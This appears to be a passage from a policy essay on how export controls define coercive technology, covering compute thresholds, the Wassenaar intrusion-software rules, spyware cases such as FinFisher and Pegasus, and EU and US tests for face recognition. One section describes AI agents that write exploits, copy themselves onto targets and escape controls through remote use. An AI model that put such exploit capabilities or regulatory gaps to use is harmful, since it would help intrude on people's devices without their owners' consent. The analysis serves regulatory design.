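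The agent entries are more relevant to a regulator concerned with coercion because they measure what the software can do, but they still don't separate coercive software from ordinary products. A security service's agent might open one case file at a time, check it against two databases and recommend whether to detain the person. That takes perhaps five steps and three tools, well under every threshold in the table. A travel company's booking assistant that works with 200 airlines and hotel chains, each through its own tool, could exceed one. Rong expects the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to be among the products affected if those companies install them abroad. The entry for fast decisions is aimed at military technology, but it may also cover the engines behind game-playing AI for *StarCraft II* and *Honor of Kings*.

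The percentages are also a problem because success rates depend on the test. An agent might complete 95% of its subtasks when filing expenses and 60% when repairing software, and an exporter would need to know which result counts.

Some of the Chinese entries do depend on a technology's purpose, and these carry the heaviest restrictions. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and of high-performance agents made solely or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. For those agents, the thresholds in the table only set how powerful an agent must be to fall under the ban.

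The ministries took comments until 15 November 2026. Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, six days after the announcement, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations.

### A face recognition model far below the line

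Calculating how much compute face recognition uses shows what a compute threshold misses. Face recognition belongs on any list of coercive technology, and researchers publish the details needed for the calculation.

A standard design is ResNet-100, a neural network with about 100 layers that turns a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Processing one image takes about 24 billion operations. A large public training set, Glint360K, has about 17 million images of 360,000 people. Developers typically run through the whole set about 20 times. Each image costs roughly three times as much in training as in use, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is:

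24 billion × 17 million × 20 × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 operations.

That is about one four-millionth of 10^26. Just one of the 10,000 chips that would need a year to reach the threshold could train this model in less than a day, again at a third of its peak speed. Using the model takes even less computation. The same chip could process 10,000 faces cropped from protest footage in about a second.

The inputs are approximate, but no plausible correction would bring the total up to the limit. A commercial developer might use ten times as many images and a network several times larger, which would raise the total perhaps a hundredfold and still leave it tens of thousands of times under the limit.

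A regulator could lower the threshold to 10^19 to cover this face recognition model, but that would also cover most language models of the past eight years, including ones that sort customer emails. Google's BERT, a 2018 language model that helped its search engine interpret queries, took roughly ten times as much computing as the face recognition model.

Other coercive functions need even less computing. Software that scores people for detention can be very simple. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared a commercial risk score used in American courts with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The formula, which could run in a spreadsheet, predicted reoffending about as accurately. Spyware may involve no training at all, since it works by exploiting flaws in the target's phone.

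### The case for thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that the thresholds were designed to address the risks of the strongest models, not to find police software. They worry that these models may help people write malware or make weapons, and may have abilities that the developer didn't expect. A regulator can't list a function that nobody has discovered yet, but training compute is a rough guide to general ability, and officials can apply it before anyone uses the model.

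Regulators can use a technical threshold as a filter without letting it settle the matter. Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer then has extra testing and security duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below the figure. In China's interim registration system, numerical thresholds determine which exporters must register, and those exporters must then state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what use. An official would need this information to identify a secret police customer.

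Governments can revise a threshold when it goes out of date, and the Chinese ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Such updates work better for controlling frontier capability than for controlling coercion. A government that controls models because they are the most advanced can reasonably stop when they no longer are, but a system for picking dissidents out of a crowd probably becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper, since more police forces can afford it.

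A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which frontier models deserve scrutiny, but it is close to useless for identifying coercive products. The strongest models can do coercive work such as reading private messages, but a much smaller model below the threshold could do a good deal of it too.

Numerical thresholds might still help within a definition based on other criteria. A rule on crowd-scanning systems could exempt any that can identify fewer than 5,000 people, such as an office door system that recognises 400 employees. But it would also exempt a police system with a watchlist of 300 journalists, unless the rule considered the system's purpose.

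## Defining by what software does: the intrusion software controls

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added hacking tools and internet surveillance systems to their dual-use list. The new entries described what the software does and contained no key lengths or processing speeds. They are the best-documented attempt in export law to define a coercive function, in this case intrusion (Grade 3). The members took four years to fix the wording, and the United States, which had agreed to the controls, took more than eight years to bring them into force.

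### Spyware for Libya and Egypt

When governments fell across the Arab world in 2011, their archives showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance and censorship tools. Anderson (2015) collected the evidence in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, written with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups. A British firm had offered the Egyptian government FinFisher, a program that secretly takes over a target's computer. Amesys, a division of the French company Bull, faced a judicial inquiry in France from 2012 over the alleged sale of an internet monitoring system to the Qaddafi government in Libya.

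Lawsuits against such companies attracted attention, but it was unclear whether they would achieve much. Export controls looked more promising because officials could stop a sale before anyone used the product. The Wassenaar members had already agreed to control devices that impersonate mobile phone masts to intercept calls. In 2013 France and Britain proposed two more entries, one for tools that break into individual devices and one for systems that monitor a whole network's traffic.

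### The definition

Under the first entry, software is "intrusion software" if it meets one condition about stealth and another about effect.

Software meets the stealth condition only if its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These are the built-in defences that stop a device from running code it shouldn't.

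To meet the effect condition, the software must also either take or alter the device's data, or change "the standard execution path of a program" so that the device carries out instructions from outside. A program normally follows its own instructions in the order its author intended. If someone sends a phone a malformed picture, and the picture viewer starts running code hidden in the file, the execution path has changed. Programmers call code that causes this an exploit.

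Notes to the definition exclude several kinds of product, including debuggers (which let programmers inspect a program while it runs), copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

The definition applies whether or not the device's owner has agreed. It may cover both the software that experts hired by a bank use to break into the bank's own network and the software that secret police use to break into a journalist's phone.

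The members then controlled the equipment and software that makers had specially built or adapted for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, along with the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In a product like FinFisher, the program that ends up on the victim's phone is therefore not controlled, while the console that the police use to build, send and operate it needs a licence.

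There were good reasons for this structure. Security researchers constantly send each other samples of malicious software, and requiring a licence for each one would slow down work on defences. According to Just Security, the drafters wanted to separate exploits from surveillance products, which take far more labour and supporting software to run. The console is also the part that vendors sell to governments and support.

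### What else met the words

The two steps worked badly together. The first definition could be broad because it controlled nothing by itself, but the second step then controlled every tool for making or handling what that definition described.

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) tests the definition on ordinary products. One is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's functions while it runs. Programmers use it to patch, monitor and debug software. Debuggers are exempt, but the exemption doesn't clearly cover a library that has other uses too. Another is BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by changing the execution path of Windows. An exporter could argue that neither product is meant to evade detection or defeat a defence, so neither meets the stealth condition.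 That argument may well be right, but a small software company would need a lawyer to make it.

Other examples are harder to dismiss. In a 2015 letter to BIS, Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, listed several defensive tools that do handle real intrusion software:

- Malware sandboxes, which run captured malicious programs in isolation so that analysts can study them, exist to communicate with intrusion software.
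- Tools that rescue files from ransomware may work by breaking into the ransomware.
- Training courses and hacking competitions have people attack deliberately weak programs, and each successful entry is intrusion software.
- Automatic exploit generators find a flaw and then write code to prove that an attacker could use it, so that the maker knows which flaws to fix first.

Automatic updating was another problem. An updater delivers new code to a machine and changes how the programs there run, and antivirus updates have to do this to software with strong protections. Spyware does similar things, and can do them through the updater itself. FinFisher's maker told its police customers that the product got onto computers by exploiting weaknesses in the way programs update themselves.

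Bratus and colleagues suggested defining "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends out data it did not create without the informed permission of the data's creator or the system's user or administrator. This is closer to what makes spyware harmful, because a spy needs to receive the data, and it puts permission into the definition. They argued that it would not cover online shops, advertisers or phone apps, but they defined informed permission as permission given through an interface that makes the recipients clear, and many ordinary apps would have trouble meeting that standard. The definition would also miss software that plants false evidence on a phone and sends nothing back.

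### The American proposal

EU countries adopted the Wassenaar text almost word for word, and it took effect there on 31 December 2014. The United States writes its own version of each change, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015) was much stricter than the original.

BIS proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada. It would remove the usual exemption for mass-market software and might ask applicants for source code. Products with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities" would face a presumption of refusal. A rootkit hides deep in a device's operating system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. BIS also stated that the entries covered penetration testing products, which testers use to attack a client's network with permission. The controlled technology, it said, included proprietary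 research on vulnerabilities.

This last point affected people who had never considered themselves exporters. Under American law, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If it shares controlled technology with a foreigner who is in the United States, the law counts that as a "deemed export". Bratus supervised graduate students from abroad, and his group could examine the security of electricity grid equipment only by working with companies under confidentiality agreements. Under the proposal, a conversation in his laboratory about unpublished work might have needed a licence.

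BIS tried to reassure people by publishing 32 answers to common questions, which explained that information about a vulnerability was not controlled but information for building a reliable exploit was. Bratus replied that nobody can separate the two, because a detailed explanation of an unknown flaw lets a competent reader exploit it, much as knowing the quadratic formula lets someone solve quadratic equations.

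BIS received almost 300 comments. Many came from companies, which argued that the entries covered more than intended and would burden ordinary security work. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) describes a scenario from the comments in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to wait for a licence before warning the company.

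The rights groups were in an awkward position because they had wanted the controls. Anderson and the other signatories still supported licensing for surveillance products that vendors sell to governments. But they asked BIS to restore the mass-market exemption, to issue broad permissions for non-government users of penetration testing tools, and to control exploit technology only when it went to governments or was for military or police purposes. They wanted to fix the function-based definition by adding a test of the recipient.

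The Washington Times (2015) reported in December that 126 House members, more than a quarter of the chamber, had asked the White House to reconsider the proposal, though other counts put the number at 125. *The Langevin-McCaul Letter Is a Triumph for Congressional Oversight on Cybersecurity*, from the trade group BSA, argued that the proposal would harm national security and do nothing to stop the spread of surveillance technology. At a hearing in January 2016 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017), Cedric Richmond of Louisiana raised the possibility that repressive governments would simply buy from criminals. That is a fair worry about exploits, but less so about a product that comes with training and a help desk.

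### The contest in Japan

Critics often cite Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for hacking phones and browsers, as proof of the damage. Hewlett-Packard (HP) sponsored it, bought the flaws contestants demonstrated, and passed them straight to the makers of the affected products. In September 2015 HP pulled out of the mobile phone edition planned for Tokyo that November.

HP withdrew because of Japan's version of the Wassenaar rules, not the American proposal. Jewel Timpe, an HP research manager, told Threatpost that the company saw no clear way to get licences in real time as flaws passed from researcher to HP to manufacturer. SC World's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that HP spent more than $1 million on the question, a figure that Timpe would not confirm. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, a message to a security mailing list, the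 organiser, Dragos Ruiu (2015), announced that the contest would go on and appealed for new sponsors.

So the episode is weaker evidence than a cancelled contest would be, but it does show that the original wording could deter a large company with good lawyers from work that clearly helps defenders. Timpe and Ruiu both found Canada's version of the same controls much easier to follow, so part of the problem was how each country applied them.

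### The repair of 2017

On 29 February 2016 the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement's intrusion software controls. Langevin said in the House that day that their aim was well-intentioned but their language was "simply too broad" (*Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, 2016). Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would ask the other members to delete the controls. Talks that year failed. In December 2017 the members kept the controls but agreed to three changes.

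The revised entry uses "command and control" in place of "operation" and "communication with", so it now covers tools for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. Anyone who studies a malicious program has to communicate with it in some way, but command and control means directing it, as the operator of a spyware console does. The change removed the strongest argument that the entry covered sandboxes and antivirus products.

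They also added a note that the controls on technology do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure means reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with such people. The researcher in the earlier scenario can now warn the foreign company at once, and a victim can send details of an infection to a specialist abroad. HP's transfers to phone manufacturers would probably have qualified too.

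The third change exempted software that only provides updates, if it works "only with the authorization of the owner or administrator" of the receiving system and the result is neither intrusion software nor a tool for handling it. These conditions separate a real update from FinFisher's imitation of one. The exemption is also the first place in the intrusion software entries where the owner's permission matters.

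The members left the definition of intrusion software unchanged and kept the word "generation", so an unpublished automatic exploit generator could still need a licence. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, a 2019 journal article, notes that many difficult problems remained in fitting offensive security tools into multilateral export controls.

### The American rule of 2021

BIS finally adopted the entries through *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets most sales go ahead without an application. Whether a sale qualifies depends on who the buyer is.

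| Buyer | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under a US embargo or listed as a state sponsor of terrorism | Yes |
| A government body, or someone acting for one, in a country that BIS lists as a security, weapons-proliferation or arms-embargo concern | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A company or individual in a country on the security or arms-embargo lists | Yes, but not if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and hospitals can also buy intrusion-related tools |
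| Anyone else | No |
| Any of the above, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission | Yes |

The last row matters most. BIS withholds the exception if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will affect information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". A hired tester has that authorisation, but a police force that hacks a suspect's phone doesn't, even with a warrant, so a sale of spyware to a friendly democracy also needs a licence. An official then decides whether the intrusion is justified, which seems right because the software can't show whether a warrant exists.

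BIS received 12 comments this time. It expected the rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure. The final rule came out in May 2022 in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2022). It kept the restriction on people acting for a government, although a commenter warned that companies would have to check researchers' affiliations before talking to them.

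BIS also wrote the test of the owner's permission into the separate licence exception for encryption. Hacking tools that use encryption normally fall under the encryption entries, so a vendor could otherwise have escaped the test by adding encryption to a product.

### The narrow entry for network surveillance

The second entry from 2013, for systems that watch internet traffic, caused much less trouble. A product falls under it only if it meets all of these conditions:

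1. It works on a "carrier class" network, such as the main internet connections of a whole country.
2. It analyses traffic at the level of applications, such as email or messaging.
3. It extracts selected content and metadata (who contacted whom, and when).
4. It indexes what it extracts.
5. Its makers specially designed it to search the results by personal identifiers, such as a name or email address, which the entry calls "hard selectors".
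6. They also specially designed it to map the relationships of a person or group.

Systems specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality are exempt. Each condition is common enough by itself. For example, an internet provider analyses traffic to find faults, and a search engine indexes content. But a product that meets all six conditions on a national network is very likely meant for mass surveillance, which is why few legitimate companies objected.

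BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explains that a carrier class network handles data from an entire city or country. The entry does not cover systems for a campus or a neighbourhood, systems that can only analyse one person or a small group at a time, or firewalls and similar security products. BIS did not expect the entry to cover many products.

This narrow definition leaves out many surveillance products. Access Now, a digital rights group, points out that mapping relationships is a sophisticated function that few products have. A government can read dissidents' email without it. Access Now also found no sign that the entry would cover the equipment that had caused most of the controversy, such as deep packet inspection systems, which read the contents of internet traffic as it passes, or the interception systems that telecoms companies install for the police.

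A control that applies only to products combining several features also gives vendors a reason to sell those features separately. BIS partly anticipated this in its 2015 proposal, noting that exporters may not ship equipment if they intend someone to combine it with other equipment into a controlled system. That restriction does not cover exporters without that intent. General-purpose AI makes the separation easier, because a security service could buy a system that meets the first five conditions and use a language model to map relationships from the extracted messages.

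### What happened to the spyware trade

The spyware trade has survived, and spyware still appears in Privacy International's global report of October 2026. The controls gave officials some power over vendors within their reach, but officials used it unevenly.

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold a product similar to FinFisher. In July 2015 someone leaked its internal files, revealing that its customers included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Uzbekistan. Many of those deals predated the controls. In 2016 Italy withdrew the company's general export licence, so it had to seek approval for each sale outside the EU. The firm later continued under a new owner and name.

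The German company behind FinFisher became insolvent in 2022, after a criminal investigation into its exports. The following year, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling its spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. The case is probably the clearest success for the controls, though the charges came years after the alleged sale.

Greece shows a different weakness, which is that officials can approve exports of products the entry covers. In 2021 its government licensed the spyware vendor Intellexa to export Predator, which infects phones, to Madagascar. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its defence ministry licenses spyware exports, and it approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that then used it on journalists and activists. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its new cyber rule, BIS put NSO on its list of restricted foreign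 companies. That measure applies to a named company, so it doesn't require a definition of spyware.

The number of sales the controls prevented is unknown, because companies rarely announce deals they abandon. But in these cases the outcome depended on whether officials wanted to refuse the licence and whether prosecutors pursued companies that didn't apply. The wording of the controls was seldom the obstacle, since officials could tell that Predator and Pegasus were spyware.

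### AI agents that find and exploit flaws

The wording matters more for AI agents, because the same agent may serve both defenders and spies. For example, a developer could sell an agent that searches software for flaws, writes an exploit to prove that each one is real, and reports it to the software's maker. A secret police force could use the same agent to break into phones. Concern about models with such abilities lay behind the US order of June 2026.

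Since the agent writes exploits, it does what the 2017 text calls "generation". Whether it needs a licence depends on whether its makers "specially designed or modified" it for that purpose. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking probably does not need one, but a version that the developer has trained further to write exploits, or a program that connects the model to a console for running attacks, probably does.

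Agents also make it hard to distinguish intrusion software from the tool that controls it. An agent might write an exploit, copy itself onto the target and decide there what to steal, acting as both the console and the program on the phone. According to BIS, software that meets the definition of intrusion software and also controls other intrusion software counts as intrusion software, and is therefore outside the entry. That answer made sense when the overlap was a technicality, but with such an agent it could leave the most dangerous product uncontrolled. A new rule should therefore control software that fits both descriptions, with an exemption for samples that people share in order to study them.

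Remote use is an even larger gap. According to BIS guidance, the export rules do not cover services, and someone who runs penetration testing software from a server in the United States is not exporting it. This helps testers with clients abroad, but it also means that a foreign intelligence service could direct an agent on an American server at phones all over the world without the developer exporting anything under this entry. A control on AI agents would have to cover remote use.

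The owner's permission is the best dividing line that nine years of argument produced, because it separates a hired tester from a spy even when their code is identical. The 2013 drafters left it out, and the members and BIS added it later, first for updates and then as a condition of the licence exception. For an agent, a drafter could include it from the start by requiring a licence unless the developer checks that customers own the systems they test or have the owner's consent. Website owners already prove control of their sites by posting a code on them, and a developer could ask for something similar. The check won't work for every target, and phones are particularly difficult because the person holding one may be a thief or a police officer rather than the owner.

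A test based only on permission would cause trouble for researchers, who often study products without asking the maker. The disclosure exemption helps because it depends on sending the results to someone who will fix the flaw, but it covers only technology. Tools depend on the licence exception, which doesn't extend to most governments on BIS's lists of concern, even when they are reporting or repairing a flaw. It also doesn't cover general sharing of exploit techniques with people who aren't responsible for a repair. An agent that finds thousands of flaws will produce a good deal of both repair information and exploit techniques, and a drafter would have to decide whether to treat an archive of unfixed flaws as research or as a weapon.

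BIS asked the public in May 2015 whether the control's wording would harm legitimate research, seventeen months after the United States had agreed to it. By then BIS could change its own rule, but it needed the agreement of 40 other governments to change the internationally agreed text. Bratus and his colleagues had found most of the problems by October 2014 by checking ordinary products against the definition one at a time.

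## Defining by design purpose: "specially designed" and facial recognition

Whether an AI agent that writes exploits needs a licence depends largely on whether its makers "specially designed or modified" it for that job. Drafters use versions of this phrase throughout the control lists, usually when they can't find a numerical threshold or precise function that identifies the product they mean. It appears in entries for military aircraft parts, spyware consoles and fingerprint database software. The phrase is useful to drafters because they can use it to distinguish products that look alike but have different purposes, such as a prisoner's bracelet and a patient's bracelet. But it is vague in ordinary English, and the United States and the EU have given it quite different meanings.

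### The American test

BIS has a single definition of "specially designed" for every entry that contains the phrase. It published a draft in June 2012, and ION, a maker of seismic survey equipment, warned that the reform would make controls stricter for goods already on the list. The final version took effect in October 2013. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describe a "catch" and "release" method, in which an exporter checks whether the definition catches an item and then whether an exemption releases it.

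An item is caught if, as a result of its development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the list entry describes. Despite the word "designed", this part of the test is mostly about what the item can do. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, considered under an entry for devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. The opener sends a coded signal to trigger something at a distance, so a bomber might adapt one. But its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonation equipment usually needs, so it falls outside the entry. A device with a longer range, better protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would fall inside.

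For parts, components, accessories, attachments and software there is a second, wider catch, which covers anything for use in or with a listed product. Alone, it would control every screw in a fighter jet, so the definition has six releases. A part or a program is not specially designed if any one of these is true:

1. Officials have already classified it as EAR99 or under an entry that doesn't use the phrase.
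2. It is a screw, washer, spring or similar small part on a fixed list.
3. It has the same function and performance, in essentially the same form, as something used in an ordinary product that is already in production.
4. Its developers knew that it was for ordinary products as well as controlled ones.
5. Its developers made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
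6. Its developers made it for products outside the list, or for those and lightly controlled ones.

An "ordinary" product here is one that the list doesn't single out, or that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest kind of control.

To use releases 4 to 6, an exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Release 3 requires no such documents, and BIS confirms that the original design intent is irrelevant to it. A component developed for a missile twenty years ago can stop being specially designed once it goes into an ordinary pickup truck.

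Changes to a product can end its release. In an example from BIS, a fuel pump from a civil aircraft keeps its release if the maker reshapes it only to fit a military aircraft, but loses it if the maker also uses stronger materials so that it pumps at a higher pressure.

The releases apply to software but not to complete products, so BIS judges a finished machine on its properties alone. A single ordinary use can be enough to release a program, and for releases 4 to 6, BIS disregards both the first use and the main market. A program that earns 95% of its revenue from secret police could therefore escape control if its developers' documents show that they also meant it for uncontrolled shop equipment.

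### The European test

The EU regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one specially designed for "the covert surveillance of natural persons". The item has to work on data from computer or telecoms systems, which it may monitor, extract, collect or analyse. EU guidelines of October 2024 explain each phrase. Any one of the four activities is enough. "Natural persons" means living human beings, so watching a building or a machine doesn't count. A device that jams mobile phones is outside the definition because it collects no data.

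The program with 95% of its revenue from secret police would probably stay under control in the EU even if it had an ordinary second use, because covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design but need not be the only one. The EU test is narrower in another way, because it applies only to covert surveillance, while the American phrase can apply to any function named in an entry.

The guidelines are not entirely clear about how to establish purpose. In the same paragraph, the Council treats an item as designed for covert surveillance if its features are "suitable for" such surveillance and "objectively enable" it. But an item can be suitable for covert surveillance without that being its main purpose. A tool that monitors users' traffic for commercial reasons may be suitable for spying on them, but the Council puts such tools outside the definition, so main purpose seems to matter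 more than suitability. The Council also lists marketing that mentions covert surveillance as a red flag. Such marketing is good evidence of purpose, but sellers can remove the mention.

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI think the definition could cover tools that trick phone networks into revealing a user's location. They also mention data-retention systems, which store intercepted material for the police, and some scanners that look for security flaws.

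The American phrase takes effect only when a list entry uses it. The EU definition doesn't need a list entry, because Article 5 uses it in a catch-all control on items for repression or serious abuses. The definition can therefore cover a product that nobody had thought of when officials last revised the list.

### Cameras, faces and whole systems

Street cameras, including high-resolution ones, are outside the EU definition of cyber-surveillance items. The Council of the European Union reasons that cameras film people rather than take data from an information system. It also says that they are not specially designed for covert surveillance and need other technology, such as AI, to do it. Both reasons are weaker when the cameras are connected to facial recognition software, and the Council accepts that the entire system "could potentially be a cyber-surveillance item".

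Classification can therefore depend on what a company ships together. A shipment of 2,000 cameras falls outside the definition, but the same cameras shipped with servers and matching software may be a cyber-surveillance item. Under the guidelines, exporters should consider whether a product could become part of an abusive system, but a buyer's intended use doesn't make a camera specially designed for covert surveillance.

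The definition does not automatically cover face and emotion recognition software, because such software has many uses besides covert surveillance. It could cover software that can monitor or analyse stored video, but the exporter must examine whether the makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. The guidelines are less helpful on location trackers. They describe how police track suspects and how employers track off-site staff, but do not specify which trackers the definition covers.

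Businesses that commented on a 2023 draft of the guidelines asked for concrete examples and case studies. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI write that the final version doesn't include any. They report that, as of October 2024, the catch-all control had rarely been used, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it.

### Surveillance in plain sight

Under the guidelines, surveillance is covert when a person "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance". Protesters in a square with cameras on every lamp post can expect it. Bromley and Maletta point out that many of the most worrying uses of facial recognition rely on visible cameras, and they find it hard to see how such systems could meet the covert test.

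CDT Europe, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had made this objection to the draft. It argued that the covert test "grossly underestimates" the harm that open surveillance can do. People who see cameras at a demonstration may keep quiet or stay at home because they know they are being watched. CDT Europe wanted the guidelines to make a clearer case for treating face and emotion recognition as cyber-surveillance.

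The final guidelines answer part of CDT Europe's criticism, but most of it still holds. Surveillance in a public place can count as covert if somebody diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed don't know about. For example, a sign might tell shoppers that a camera is there to prevent theft, while the police search its recordings for trade unionists. The rule is much less useful against live face scanning that a government openly announces. And because the definition depends on design, an official would still have to show that the vendor built the software mainly for the hidden purpose.

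The drafters chose "covert" because most of the products that prompted European controls, such as spyware and interception systems, work in secret, and the word keeps doorbell cameras and passport gates out of the definition. But "without consent" would probably have excluded most of those cameras and gates too, while covering a facial recognition scan of a protest. "Covert" also excludes prison tags, because their wearers know about them, though BIS has listed such tags for years.

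### The American proposal on face recognition

By contrast, the entries that BIS (2024) proposed in July 2024 do not depend on whether the surveillance is covert. BIS argued that there was "no longer any effective difference" between systems that need a person's cooperation and systems that can work without their knowledge, because the cameras are small and easy to hide.

One change would have added "facial recognition systems" to 3A981, the entry that already covers polygraphs, fingerprint systems and location bracelets for prisoners. The other was to 3D980, the matching entry for software, which would have covered software specially designed to analyse and match "voice, fingerprints, or facial features" in order to recognise faces. This wording is muddled because matching voices or fingerprints doesn't recognise a face, so an exporter of voice-matching software couldn't be sure whether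 the entry applied. Related technology would have come under a third entry, 3E980, and exporters would have needed a licence for most countries.

Both entries excluded authentication and detection. Detection software recognizes that a person is in the picture without identifying them, as a car does when it brakes for a pedestrian. Excluding it keeps many harmless products out of the licensing system. But the police can track a person without knowing their name. Software that follows a marcher from camera to camera by their coat and walk, until an officer can stop them, does not match facial features, so it would have fallen outside the software entry.

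The proposal's introduction described a control on systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, and called it narrowly tailored. The entries are much broader and mention neither mass surveillance nor crowds. The hardware entry covers face recognition systems whatever their purpose, because "specially designed" applies there only to components and accessories. The software entry does have a test of purpose, but the purpose is matching faces. Read literally, the two entries would cover a casino's system for spotting banned gamblers and a museum's program for naming people in old photographs.

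BIS seems to have expected exporters to follow the narrow version, because it predicted fewer than 200 licence applications from the whole proposal, which also included a control on sales to foreign security bodies. Some readers mistook the introduction for the rule. Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes a control on systems "particularly designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning". An exporter who relied on that description could have broken the law, because the entry determines what needs a licence.

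BIS could have narrowed the entries later through guidance, as it did for fingerprints. The fingerprint wording in 3A981 is broad and includes analysers and cameras, but BIS's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment* explains that the targets are whole systems, and their support equipment, that would be useful for large-scale identification. The 2024 introduction described a similar aim for faces. Putting the limit in the entry itself would have been safer, because exporters and courts would have had to apply it.

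The exclusion for access control was too broad. It covered items that "facilitate individual access to personal devices or facilities", such as a face scanner on an office door. That wording might also cover a scanner at a checkpoint outside a housing estate, where police make residents of a persecuted minority scan their faces to get home. The vendor could argue that the system only gives residents access, even though it also identifies them and records when they come and go. A drafter could close this gap by limiting the exclusion to systems whose users enrolled by choice.

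The American releases would have opened another gap. Suppose a company uses one matching program in both its door locks and its crowd scanners. It could argue that release 3 applies to the program, because the same software already runs in an uncontrolled product. BIS might answer that the crowd version performs differently because it works better on blurred or distant faces. If the two versions are identical, the company would have a strong case. The assembled crowd scanner would still need a licence, because 3A981 names such systems. An ordinary security camera sold as a component would probably be released, which is roughly the result the EU reaches.

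BIS received 17 comments on the whole proposal. It probably withdrew the proposal in 2025, and 3A981 still doesn't mention faces. An American company therefore generally needs a crime-control licence to export a fingerprint retrieval system but not a face recognition system. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) saw signs that BIS would issue more rules in the second half of 2026, so the agency could return to face recognition, though that may not be a priority.

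### Finding purpose in how developers made a model

Neither the American nor the European test was written with AI models in mind. To apply them, an official needs evidence of what a model is for, and its weights provide little of it. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI looks for that evidence at successive stages of development, from the learning algorithm to the finished system.

In a hypothetical case, a company buys the right to adapt a general-purpose AI model and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset contains 50,000 police case files, each labelled with whether officers detained the suspect, and street camera images paired with identity photographs. The company then connects the model to an interior ministry's cameras and identity database, and adds a screen that ranks people for arrest.

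| Stage | What it can show about purpose | The police product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Very little, because developers use the same methods for almost everything | The same training method as a model that reads invoices |
| Training data | A good deal, if developers chose and labelled the data for a task | Case files labelled by detention; camera images paired with identity photographs |
| Trained model | What the model does better than the one it came from | Better at matching blurred faces; gives each person a detention score |
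| Integration | What the model is connected to, and what its output is for | Live cameras, an identity database and an arrest list |

Brockmann doesn't rank the stages, but integration is usually the most revealing, because a ranked arrest list has few other uses, while camera images paired with identity photographs might also be used to train a passport gate. He cautions that these indicators don't replace the usual assessment of the item, and that states differ in how strictly they read "specially designed or modified".

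The original model's developer made it for general use, so release 5 should apply in the United States if the developer kept documents to prove it. The EU definition doesn't cover the model either, because covert surveillance was not its main purpose.

The fine-tuned version is harder to defend, though the company might claim that it is the same general-purpose product with small adjustments. The fuel pump is a useful comparison. Converting the model to run on the ministry's computers changes only its fit, but teaching it to recognise blurred faces changes its performance, which BIS defines for software as its effectiveness at a designated function. The fine-tuned model should therefore count as a new item with its own purpose, which the company's contract and training data would show.

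Even then, an American official would have to ask which entry the model was specially designed for. The 2024 entries would have covered the face matching. No entry covers ranking people for detention (Grade 4), so even clear proof that the company built the model for that job would make no difference.

The EU definition would probably cover the ranking, because the model analyses data about people who may know about the cameras but can't expect software to score them for arrest. Coverage would be less certain if the model read only the files of people already charged, because they know that the police hold a file on them. The EU test therefore handles hidden scoring better than the American proposal does, but is worse at covering the open scanning of crowds.

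### Designed for everything

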